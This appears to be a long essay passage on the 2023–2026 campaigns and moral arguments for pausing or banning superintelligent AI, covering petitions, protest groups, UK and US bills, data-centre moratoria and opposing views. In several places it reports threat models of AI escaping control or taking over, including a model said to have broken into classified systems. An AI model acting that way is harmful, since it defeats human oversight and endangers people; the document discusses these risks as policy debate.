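|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Profound risks to society; unelected executives should not decide | At least six months, for writing safety rules | Over 30,000, led by AI scientists and technology executives | No company paused |
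| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Danger of human extinction | None | Hundreds of experts, with the heads of three leading AI companies | Wide publicity, no restriction |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | Some risks are unacceptable to everyone | None; agreement wanted by the end of 2026 | Over 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates | US opposition; no agreement by October 2026 |
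| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Loss of livelihood, liberty, dignity and control; national security; extinction | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | 71,390 by July 2026, from scientists to clergy and politicians of left and right | Bills with a similar aim in two countries; no law by October 2026 |

The first and last rows differ most in how long the restriction would last. In 2023, developers could wait out the minimum period, but under the 2025 statement they would have to wait for scientists to agree, which might never happen. Signatories did not agree on what to call this. Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a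 demand for adequate safety measures. In the same release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Both men could sign the 2025 statement, but if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, Moore might still have several reasons to object, while Russell would have little reason to. The title of thezvi's blog post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, follows Russell's reading.

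The second condition requires public consent, whereas its absence was only a complaint in the 2023 letter. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled only Americans, 64 percent of whom thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everybody except the 5 percent who supported the unregulated status quo, but whether people support the status quo is a different question from whether they want a race. The institute also did not specify whose consent would be enough, or whether a government would measure it by a vote or by another poll. If people voted for superintelligence,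 the consent argument would support development, and a campaigner who still objected would need another reason.

Narrowing what the restriction covered probably helped the coalition most. A halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped every leading company's next product. A ban on superintelligence leaves those products alone, so signatories could praise AI while opposing the field's most ambitious goal. Moore wanted "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said much the same. They could therefore answer the charge that restricting AI would abandon the sick. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

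But a company could comply with the ban and still build systems far more capable than GPT-4, which the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had wanted to prevent. The call for a ban drew broad support, but its first signatories did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the earlier statement on extinction risk.

### Protesters, lobbyists and a book

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. He and a handful of others held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Its volunteers hold lawful demonstrations and write to their representatives. PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. These two conditions are close to those in the October 2025 statement, which suggests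 that part of the shift from "pause" to "prohibition" was a change of label. The main difference is that PauseAI's halt would start much sooner, with systems well short of superintelligence.

Activists in the San Francisco area founded Stop AI in 2024 to demand a permanent ban through civil disobedience. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Some hoped to argue in court that they had broken a minor law out of necessity, to prevent a much greater harm. This argument takes the extinction frame literally. If AI might kill everyone, blocking a door is a small wrong by comparison, but the same reasoning could excuse much worse acts, so a movement that uses it has to state firmly which acts it rules out. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a man who had been associated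 with Stop AI. The group said that he was no longer a member and restated its commitment to non-violence.

Two hunger strikes began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and asked the company to stop racing to develop AI. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asked only that the company's head, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Neither striker got what he asked for. Hunger strikers take the suffering on themselves, so they avoid the objection that blockades burden other people. But they put pressure on a company only if its leaders or the public care what happens to them.

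ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, focuses on legislators. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed prohibiting superintelligence for twenty years. Its staff brief politicians and supply them with texts. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt asked what the government planned to do about an international *moratorium* on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties backed the proposal. By the time Sobel argued for a ban in PoliticsHome, over 125 parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

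Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the campaign's best-known argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers do not design an AI system's goals line by line. Training produces a system that behaves well in the situations it has encountered, but nobody can check what it would pursue once it was much more capable than people. They conclude that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would use the world's resources to pursue its own goals, and we would die as a side effect. Each step is open to dispute, and the certainty in the title is justified only if all of them are correct.

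The book did two things that the 2023 letters had not. Its title challenged the framing of AI as a race between countries. If the first superintelligence kills everyone whoever builds it, no country can win by getting there first, and a halt by American companies alone would not be enough. The book therefore called for a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with force as a last resort against countries that build in secret. It also urged readers to contact politicians, and its website collected pledges to march in Washington if 100,000 people signed up. The actor Stephen Fry, who endorsed the book, signed the superintelligence statement a month later. In November 2025 researchers at the same institute published a draft of such a treaty, which they presented as one way to carry out the statement. They thought it might postpone superintelligence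 for decades.

### An insider's warning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were not "acting responsibly", and that the race towards self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. But he still believed that Anthropic was trying its best, so the two colleagues accepted much the same danger and reached different conclusions about whether it was right to stay.

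British politicians took up the warning at once. Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to him and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. That makes sense if he meant that companies should not judge their own risks, but it is a much weaker argument for a ban, because the case for a ban depends on the warnings being true.

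In the United States, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* presented Coxon's warning as part of the case for legislation. The legislative campaign had already begun on both sides of the Atlantic when he resigned. ControlAI's draft bill was online by May 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his plans before Coxon left. Coxon added the testimony of a man who had given up his job. Like the Statement on AI Risk three years earlier, his testimony relies on expert authority, which fits awkwardly with the demand that the public should decide.

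*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article in the Jakarta Post, argues that nobody can now easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. It cites the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who had asked companies to pace their progress, and Altman and Musk, who agreed with him. The point is fair, although company heads had already signed a warning about extinction in 2023, and only their request for slower work was newer. Employees also asked for slower work, which still falls well short of a ban, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

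### The British bill

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP propose a law in a short speech. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised vast benefits for medicine and science, but that a superintelligence on British soil would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He said the country had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

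The moral argument had shifted from consent to security. The Jakarta Post article explains that security is an attractive argument because governments accept economic costs for it that they would not accept for ordinary regulation. But ministers usually tell the public less about security than about anything else. A campaign that says the people must decide, and then asks for the powers of a security state, will have to explain how the people would control those powers.

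ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the draft that was online in May, shows what enforcing a ban might involve, though Sobel's final text may differ. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can get round or disable the government, the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it avoids arguments about intelligence tests. However, nobody can safely find out whether a system meets the definition by waiting to see if it does such damage.

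The draft therefore targets the steps that lead to superintelligence, which it calls precursors. Suppliers of computing power would keep registers of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to attack computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A person who deliberately set out to automate AI research would commit an offence. So would anyone who deliberately trained a system to be materially better at cyberattacks in order to help develop superintelligence, and a court would presume a substantial risk wherever such an improvement had occurred. The ban might affect today's projects, because a company could break it with a system far short of superintelligence.

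Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would order the offending models destroyed. A defendant accused of deliberate development could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits "of any kind". In the first section's terms, that is a rule of duty, even though supporters defend it by its consequences. The draft's statement of purpose calls for "effective prevention" and omits both of the October 2025 statement's conditions for lifting a ban, which depended on what scientists and the public might later conclude.

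More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support on 11 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security. Ministers also rejected a "kill switch", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection is about effectiveness and leaves open whether building superintelligence would be wrong.

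Burnham gave his AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. A month after the bill was introduced, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's lawyers thought the bill was unlikely to get much further. Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government help. Sobel wrote that his bill would compel the government to reckon with the threat, which a bill can do even if it doesn't pass.

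### The American bill

Sanders announced his legislation on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him demanding both an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He said that people throughout the world, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. The October 2025 statement made the same argument from consent, but Sanders attached it to a left-wing complaint about wealth and power, which Bannon's followers and Moore's congregations may not share in the same form.

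Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency was running and had set clear rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The government would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The bill therefore combines a temporary pause, like the one called for in 2023, with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

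The summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This threshold is much lower than the one in the October 2025 statement, which is outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An opponent could argue that existing systems already match people across a broad range of tasks, and that the law would require destroying them. To keep the support of people who like AI tools, sponsors would need to tighten the definition.

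Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This is an unusual argument for a ban, since he accepts that superintelligence could go extremely well but objects to taking the risk.

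The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar used this against him, but the remark is poor evidence of Trump's position on the ban. Trump was announcing that official documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" sounded fake. Common Dreams observes that he did not seem to know the word had a narrower meaning. His opposition to slowing AI was already clear without this remark. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won both houses in November's elections.

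### Moratoria on data centres

While petitioners asked governments to halt AI, some local authorities were blocking new data centres. Such restrictions began before the AI boom. In 2019 Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for about a year because they took up scarce land and strained the electricity grid, then let construction resume under stricter rules. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year after residents feared for their drinking water. That month the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre that residents opposed because of its demand for water and power.

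Residents who oppose data centers argue mainly from fairness and local consent. They ask why they should pay higher electricity bills, or live with noise and falling water tables, so that a distant company can profit. Officials have often signed confidentiality agreements with developers, so residents learn about a project late and conclude that someone has already decided for them. People can make these complaints without believing in superintelligence or thinking that AI is bad.

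These campaigns have one great advantage over the petitions because a town council already has the power to reject a building. But a developer can go elsewhere. The company behind the Tucson project pursued it outside the city limits, with a design that needed far less water. This addressed some of the residents' objections but did not reduce the danger that PauseAI fears, because moving a data center does not make the models trained there less capable.

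The campaigns against data centres and superintelligence partly overlap. Both say that companies are imposing something on people who never agreed to it, and both target computing power. Large AI models require data centres, and ControlAI's draft would monitor who uses them. A national halt on data centre construction would slow AI as well as protect rivers. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for such a halt. Sanders called for a moratorium a few days later, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. He is the clearest link between the two campaigns because he later sponsored the superintelligence ban.

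The two groups would be satisfied by different things. A developer that pays for new power lines, recycles its water and shares its tax payments may win the neighbours' consent without making superintelligence any safer. Sobel's supporters could get their ban and still welcome new data centres for hospitals and ordinary business software, which the residents of St. Charles would have the same reasons to oppose.

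## What moral reasons are given for restricting AI development?

People who want restrictions on AI development mainly give five moral reasons. They say that the danger is too great, that nobody asked the public, that some decisions should be left to humans, that a few people gain while others bear the burdens, and that AI systems might themselves suffer. A campaigner can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest, and the reasons do not all support the same law.

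### Precaution

The argument from precaution is about disasters that nobody could reverse:

- It is wrong to take a serious risk of killing everyone if waiting would make the risk much smaller.
- Building superintelligence with today's methods carries such a risk.
- Waiting would make the risk much smaller, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control such systems.
- So it is wrong to build superintelligence now.

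Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, defended the second premise in a June 2026 article for the online magazine Persuasion. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he argues that developers can't explain how the systems they train work, and he cites Dario Amodei's estimate that we understand about 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. Meanwhile, he says, the leading companies are trying to build systems that could overpower a country's security forces. He adds that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with an unsafe version.

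Miotti concludes that the only solution is an international prohibition. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement whose members verify each other's compliance. If an outsider tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. He thinks this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. He expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to make a ban harder to enforce, perhaps within a few years, so he wants governments to act before then.

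Miotti also points out that people once called nuclear non-proliferation unrealistic, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is a weaker precedent than he suggests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they have held back partly because their enemies could retaliate. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone from building it, and if his other premises are right, a single violation could be fatal.

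The philosopher Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, objected that the warnings were hopelessly vague. He argued that Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky had not explained how AI would go from ChatGPT to ending humanity, and he thought that most of the serious risks came from the people who control AI. The complaint about vagueness is less convincing now. According to Miotti, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026, broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. That partly explains how an AI system could get out of the computers it runs on, but not why it would turn on people if it did.

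Joe Carlsmith makes a more qualified case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic, one of the companies that any restriction would bind, and says he is speaking only for himself. He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers have too little of it at any stage, the next generation of systems may destroy humanity. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic scenarios, only a significant slowdown would save us. Carlsmith replies that in those scenarios, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse.

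A common objection to holding back is that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that it has to be one, and illustrates why with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If you expect your rival to race, you should probably race too, because that lowers the risk and you would rather be in charge afterwards. But if you expect your rival to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. Each side then does best by matching the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In that situation, a government that is sure its rival will cheat may bring about the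 race it fears. Carlsmith admits that the model fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government will race regardless. He also worries that international enforcement would concentrate power, and that a badly designed agreement would give authoritarian states an advantage.

If the argument from precaution is sound, it justifies either a ban on superintelligence or a halt at each stage until developers meet a safety standard. Miotti's article sets no condition for lifting the ban. Carlsmith wants a procedure for approving each new level of capability, and he criticises advocates who demand a formal proof or a near-complete consensus, because people die and other catastrophes may happen during the wait. In his view, a halt should last only as long as the extra time reduces the danger by more than the harm the delay causes. This implies that the case for waiting would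 weaken if safety research stopped making progress, even though superintelligence would be as dangerous as before.

### Consent

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. The article is a polemic, but Sam Altman, whom it criticises, made the same point in 2016. He said OpenAI was planning to let people across much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held those elections.

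Using AI products does not amount to consenting to the risks of AI development, although some people reply that it does. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to let its maker build a system that might kill her, and she probably doesn't know that the company is trying to build one. People who have never used a chatbot face the same danger.

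The argument's main premise is that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. A better objection is that this premise seems to rule out things almost everyone accepts.

Plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground, who, unlike the passengers, didn't choose the risk. Yet hardly anyone thinks an airline needs permission from every household under its routes. The danger to each household is tiny, as we know from decades of accident records. Regulators can also learn from a disaster, as when authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

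With most vaccines, patients or their parents agree to the injection, and the person who takes the risk also gets the protection. The oral polio vaccine is a harder case because it contains a weakened live virus, which can spread to people who never took the vaccine and, very rarely, paralyse them. Governments used it anyway because polio was a far greater danger to the same people. In 2000, the United States switched to an injected vaccine with no live virus. By then, the oral vaccine was causing nearly all of the country's few remaining polio cases.

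Nuclear power is the closest comparison to AI. People who live near a reactor can't opt out of the risk, and an accident can leave land uninhabitable for decades. Governments therefore make operators prove in detail that a reactor is safe before it starts, and some have also held referendums. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never went into service. Many Austrians oppose the Czech reactors at Temelín, near their border, but they have no vote on them.

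Societies do not require everyone's consent to a risk, but they tend to accept an imposed one when it is small and well measured, when the people exposed to it also benefit, when somebody will be left to correct a mistake, and when a public body with the power to refuse has approved it. Superintelligence might benefit everyone, but it largely fails the other conditions. The extinction risk that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimated is large, and his figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Nobody would be left after an extinction to correct the mistake, and company executives, not a public body, decide whether to proceed.

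The premise is much more plausible in a weaker form, which says that nobody may impose a grave risk on the public without approval from a body that answers to the public. Carlsmith proposes something similar. He says AI companies should have to prove safety in at least as much detail as nuclear operators and airlines do, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies the result. But an engineer can certify that a system meets the standard without asking anyone whether they accept the remaining danger. *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick*, goes further and argues for a referendum on transformative technologies that affect all of humanity.

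Even if a referendum approved the risk, it is not obvious that 51 percent of voters are entitled to accept a one-in-ten chance of death on behalf of the other 49 percent, or that voters in one country are entitled to accept it for the rest of the world. If they are not, no vote could provide valid consent, and the argument from consent supports a permanent ban. Opponents of restriction can reply that nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to wait for better medicines.

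The argument from consent most naturally supports a halt until the public, or a legislature on its behalf, votes to authorise the work. A scientific discovery would not justify lifting the halt unless it showed that the danger was as small as the danger planes pose to people on the ground, in which case consent would hardly be necessary.

### Dignity and the limits of delegation

Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges has religious counterparts. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, contains a careful argument of this kind:

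- To be morally responsible for a decision, one must make it freely and accept its consequences.
- Human beings can do this, and machines cannot.
- Somebody must be morally responsible for decisions that affect people's lives.
- So human beings must keep the ultimate responsibility for decisions that they make with AI.

The Vatican gives two kinds of reason for the second premise. The first is that current technology cannot reproduce moral discernment or form authentic relationships. The second is about the nature of human intelligence: a person's understanding develops through having a body, falling ill, being reconciled with an enemy or watching a sunset, and in the Vatican's view no device that works only on data can match this. Engineers might one day remove the first reason, but improving a system's performance would not remove the second.

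The Vatican also warns against comparing people and machines too closely. If we value people for the work they can do, an unconscious patient or a frail old man seems worth less than a capable machine. The note instead bases human worth on people being created in the image of God. Readers who do not believe in God can still accept the conclusion, since equal human dignity also underlies human rights, which the Vatican describes as common ground.

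The most serious difficulty is that insisting on a human being may leave people worse off. In a village without a doctor, a patient may have to choose between a machine's diagnosis and none. But the Vatican does not object to machines that help. It hopes that AI will improve agriculture and education, and asks that human beings remain accountable at each stage. A health service could comply by letting software make the diagnosis and naming a clinician who answers for it. However, a clinician who has to approve two hundred diagnoses in a morning might approve them all, and would then be responsible in name only. The rule will work only if it also gives clinicians enough time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

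Other religious leaders have taken similar positions. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement denying moral agency to any technology. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged them to work towards banning autonomous weapons.

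His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers' rights during industrialisation. The date connects human dignity with economic justice. According to the US bishops' conference in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch, and Church leaders had been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade. Olah's invitation suggests that the Pope hopes to influence these companies, not just condemn them.

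The argument from dignity mostly justifies banning machines from particular roles, such as deciding whom to kill or how long to imprison someone. It could also justify a ban on superintelligence if steering humanity's future is one of the roles that people must not give up. Handing that role to a superintelligence would then be wrong even if the system were wise and kind, which is a much stronger claim than the argument from precaution makes. Lifting these restrictions would require showing that a machine can be a moral agent, not just that it is accurate. The Vatican's account of a person seems to rule that out.

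### Justice

The argument from justice extends the complaint of residents who oppose data centres:

- It is unfair for some people to keep the gains from an activity while others, who had no say in it, bear the costs.
- The owners of AI companies gain the most, while workers, artists and towns near data centres bear much of the cost.
- So governments should restrict AI development until its owners share the gains or stop imposing the costs.

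Truthdig accuses AI companies of polluting the environment and exploiting everyone's work on the internet for profit, while predicting that AI will take people's jobs. Silk adds that someone may generate a song in a musician's voice before the law has settled who owns it. Such laws may take years to write, which he suggests could be a reason to slow AI development until society catches up. The Vatican objects to the concentration of mainstream AI in a few companies, and quotes Pope Francis's view that digital technology has widened differences in political influence as well as wealth.

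The second premise is an empirical claim, and advocates do not always check such claims. Silk repeats a well-known claim that one AI model can emit five times as much carbon dioxide as a car in its lifetime. The figure comes from a 2019 estimate for an unusually energy-intensive way of designing a model, and ordinary training at the time used far less energy.

Economists have a standard objection to restricting AI to protect workers. If AI makes society richer overall, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so a government should tax the companies and let them continue. The best reply is a political one, that winners who could pay compensation often don't. Weavers who lost their living to the power loom gained little from the wealth of later generations. Workers have some bargaining power while companies still need them, but they would have much less if AI did most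 of their work, and a tax that the owners promised today might then be hard to collect. This is a reason to settle the terms of compensation early. It supports a temporary halt only if legislators can't settle them while development continues.

Arguments from justice mainly support taxes, payment to artists for the use of their work, rules on who pays for electricity, and a local right to refuse a data centre. A halt would be a way to force owners to accept such terms. Economic evidence, such as figures on wages, royalties and household bills, would end the complaint. Proof that a system was safe would not address it, because a translator could still lose her job to a safe system.

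### The suffering of AI systems

The other arguments concern harm to human beings. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a restriction to protect machines. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His argument has three steps:

- Nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
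- Conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers, and people might be unable to undo it.
- So everyone who wants to prevent this should also want to find out what consciousness and suffering are, and nobody should take the risk before then.

Metzinger assumes that any being that can suffer matters morally, whatever its body is made of. There may never be any conscious machines, but because software is easy to copy, there could also be far more of them than humans. He sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so a machine would not need to be intelligent to suffer. Companies might even have a commercial reason to create suffering, if a system that could not escape its own distress learned faster.

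Metzinger names four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Some of its states must feel bad to it. And it must be unable to recognise these states as mere representations, so that it can't distance itself from them. If engineers reliably blocked any one of these conditions, the system would not suffer. They might try to keep the useful function of pain, which is to steer behaviour away from damage, without the bad feeling, but *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that this can be done.

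*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says Metzinger's argument is unsound because it rests on a category error. Metzinger claims only that we don't know whether artificial consciousness will ever arise, so a critic would have to show that it is impossible to defeat his argument. The charge would succeed if computation were the wrong kind of thing to feel pain, as a number is the wrong kind of thing to have a colour, but we have no accepted theory of consciousness that would settle this.

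The same ignorance makes Metzinger's ban hard to write. It covers research that "knowingly risks" artificial consciousness, but without a theory of consciousness nobody can say which research does. The ban might stop nearly all advanced AI if a small chance is enough, but it would stop almost nothing if researchers have to believe that consciousness is likely, since most can honestly say they don't. Metzinger suggests a provisional definition, on which a system is conscious if it continuously maintains a model of the whole space of things it could attend to, and includes this model within that space. An inspector could at least start from that, although many scientists would reject it. He also concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

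Metzinger wants to revise the moratorium as knowledge improves, so it could end before 2050 or continue afterwards. With a good theory of consciousness and an account of suffering that applied to machines as well as animals, legislators would know which systems to permit. Metzinger gives priority to preventing suffering, but people who think that creating happiness matters as much may want to lift the ban sooner, because it would also prevent machines from enjoying their existence.

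### Allies who need different laws

People can sign a petition without resolving these differences, but legislators have to decide what to prohibit and who may grant permission. The table compares how far five possible laws would satisfy the arguments above.

| Law | Precaution | Consent | Dignity | Justice | AI suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ban on superintelligence | Yes, if countries can enforce it | Yes, until the public decides otherwise | Partly; weaker systems could still sentence or kill people | No; existing systems still replace workers | Partly; simple systems might suffer too |
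| Independent safety certificate for each new system | Yes, if the tests are reliable | Only if an accountable body sets the standard | No | No | Only if the tests cover suffering |
| Ban on machines in certain roles | No | No | Yes | Partly; it protects some jobs | No |
| Taxes, royalties and local vetoes | No | Partly; neighbours get a say | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on research that risks machine consciousness | Only if it also stops dangerous systems | No | No | No | Yes |

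Some of these restrictions would also conflict with each other. Carlsmith wants researchers to spend a pause studying real AI systems, and to use AI to speed up the work. Metzinger's ban would forbid any of this work that researchers knew might create artificial consciousness. A treaty strong enough to satisfy Miotti would require officials to closely control the world's advanced chips, and people who object that a few executives hold too much power may also object to giving that power to a few officials.

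The Vatican and Metzinger disagree about what an AI system is. *Antiqua et nova* describes AI as "a tool, not a person" and denies that any AI application can genuinely feel empathy. Someone who believes this has little reason to protect machines from suffering. If machines did come to suffer, as Metzinger fears, the same belief could lead people to mistreat beings that deserved protection.

A proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would divide the coalition differently. He has argued that developers should give up systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and build AI tools instead. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes. The proposal would probably satisfy many people who fear losing control of AI, but it would not help an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator, because Aguirre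 would allow that kind of tool.

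## Why do opponents say that restriction would itself be wrong?

Some opponents of restricting AI think the danger is imaginary. Others accept that AI might kill everyone but still think a pause or a ban would be wrong, because sick people would die waiting for cures, or because only careful developers would obey. Opponents disagree with each other about as much as supporters do, and a few of their arguments contradict each other.

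### People who die waiting

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that to let people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder". He also called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he would lose money if governments restricted them. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, though:

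- It is wrong to keep people from a treatment that would save their lives, unless doing so prevents something worse.
- More capable AI would produce such treatments.
- Restricting AI would delay them, and people would die in the meantime.
- So it is wrong to restrict AI, unless doing so prevents something worse.

A legislature that halts research resembles a man who holds back a lifeguard. We would blame him for the drowning even though he never touched the swimmer. "Murder" is still the wrong word for what the legislature does, since a murderer means to kill.

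Critics of drug regulators have argued this way for decades. They say officials have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the victims of a dangerous drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one never know that it could have helped. The thalidomide case, however, supports caution. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, refused to approve the drug in 1960 without better evidence of safety, which spared the United States most of the birth defects that it caused in more than 10,000 children elsewhere.

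The number of deaths a restriction would cause depends on whether the cures require the systems it forbids. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that people could keep using today's models during a halt, and that these models could transform medicine on their own. If so, a halt would cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen supposes, and a ban on superintelligence might cause fewer still. Opponents can answer that the greatest benefit, a treatment for ageing itself, may require superintelligence.

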